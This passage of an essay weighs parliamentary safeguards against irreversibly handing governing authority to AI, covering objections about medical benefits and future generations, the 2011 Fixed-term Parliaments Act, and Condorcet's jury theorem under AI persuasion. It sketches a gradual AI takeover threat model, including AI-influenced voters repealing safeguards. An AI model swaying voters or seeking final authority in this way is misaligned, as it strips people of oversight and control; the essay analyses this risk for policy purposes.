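Barnett wants AI to develop faster because he expects it to save lives. If AI would save 10,000 lives a year in the country's hospitals, a two-year waiting period would lead to 20,000 preventable deaths. This is a strong objection to applying every safeguard to every act. But hospitals can use AI to read scans and choose treatments without putting it in charge of the courts, so parliament could pass the medical acts quickly and keep the long wait for the few acts it could not reverse. The objection would be much stronger if AI could provide these benefits only when it had final authority over decisions, but nobody has shown that this is the case.

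Another objection is that safeguards let the present generation impose its preferences on later ones. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because the dead have no right to bind the living. A rule that AI may never hold any power could also be unjust to AI systems, if they turn out to have moral status. These objections count against permanent bans, but much less against expiry dates and tests of whether a handover can be reversed, which leave later people more choices. An irreversible handover would bind later generations more tightly than any of these rules. Even Germany's constitution lets the German people replace it with a new one.

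Voters already influenced by AI could also vote the safeguards away. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to approve an early election. In 2019 the government failed three times to get that many votes, so it called the election through an ordinary act, which needed only a simple majority. As it happened, 438 of the 650 members voted for that act, just over two-thirds, but it would have passed with fewer. Parliament repealed the 2011 law in 2022. A safeguard of this kind must also be hard to remove, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the two-thirds rule, and the country needs a court that will enforce that requirement.

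Large electorates do not reliably correct such mistakes. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, the standard argument that majorities find the right answer. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if AI persuasion lowers each voter's chance to 45%, the majority is wrong about as often. If all the voters follow one adviser who is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which some people would deny when the question is who should govern.

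Parliament would therefore do better to adopt its safeguards before the first act than before the twentieth. But a five-sixths majority and a yearly test of reversal would seem excessive to members who thought they were only approving software to choose tax audits.
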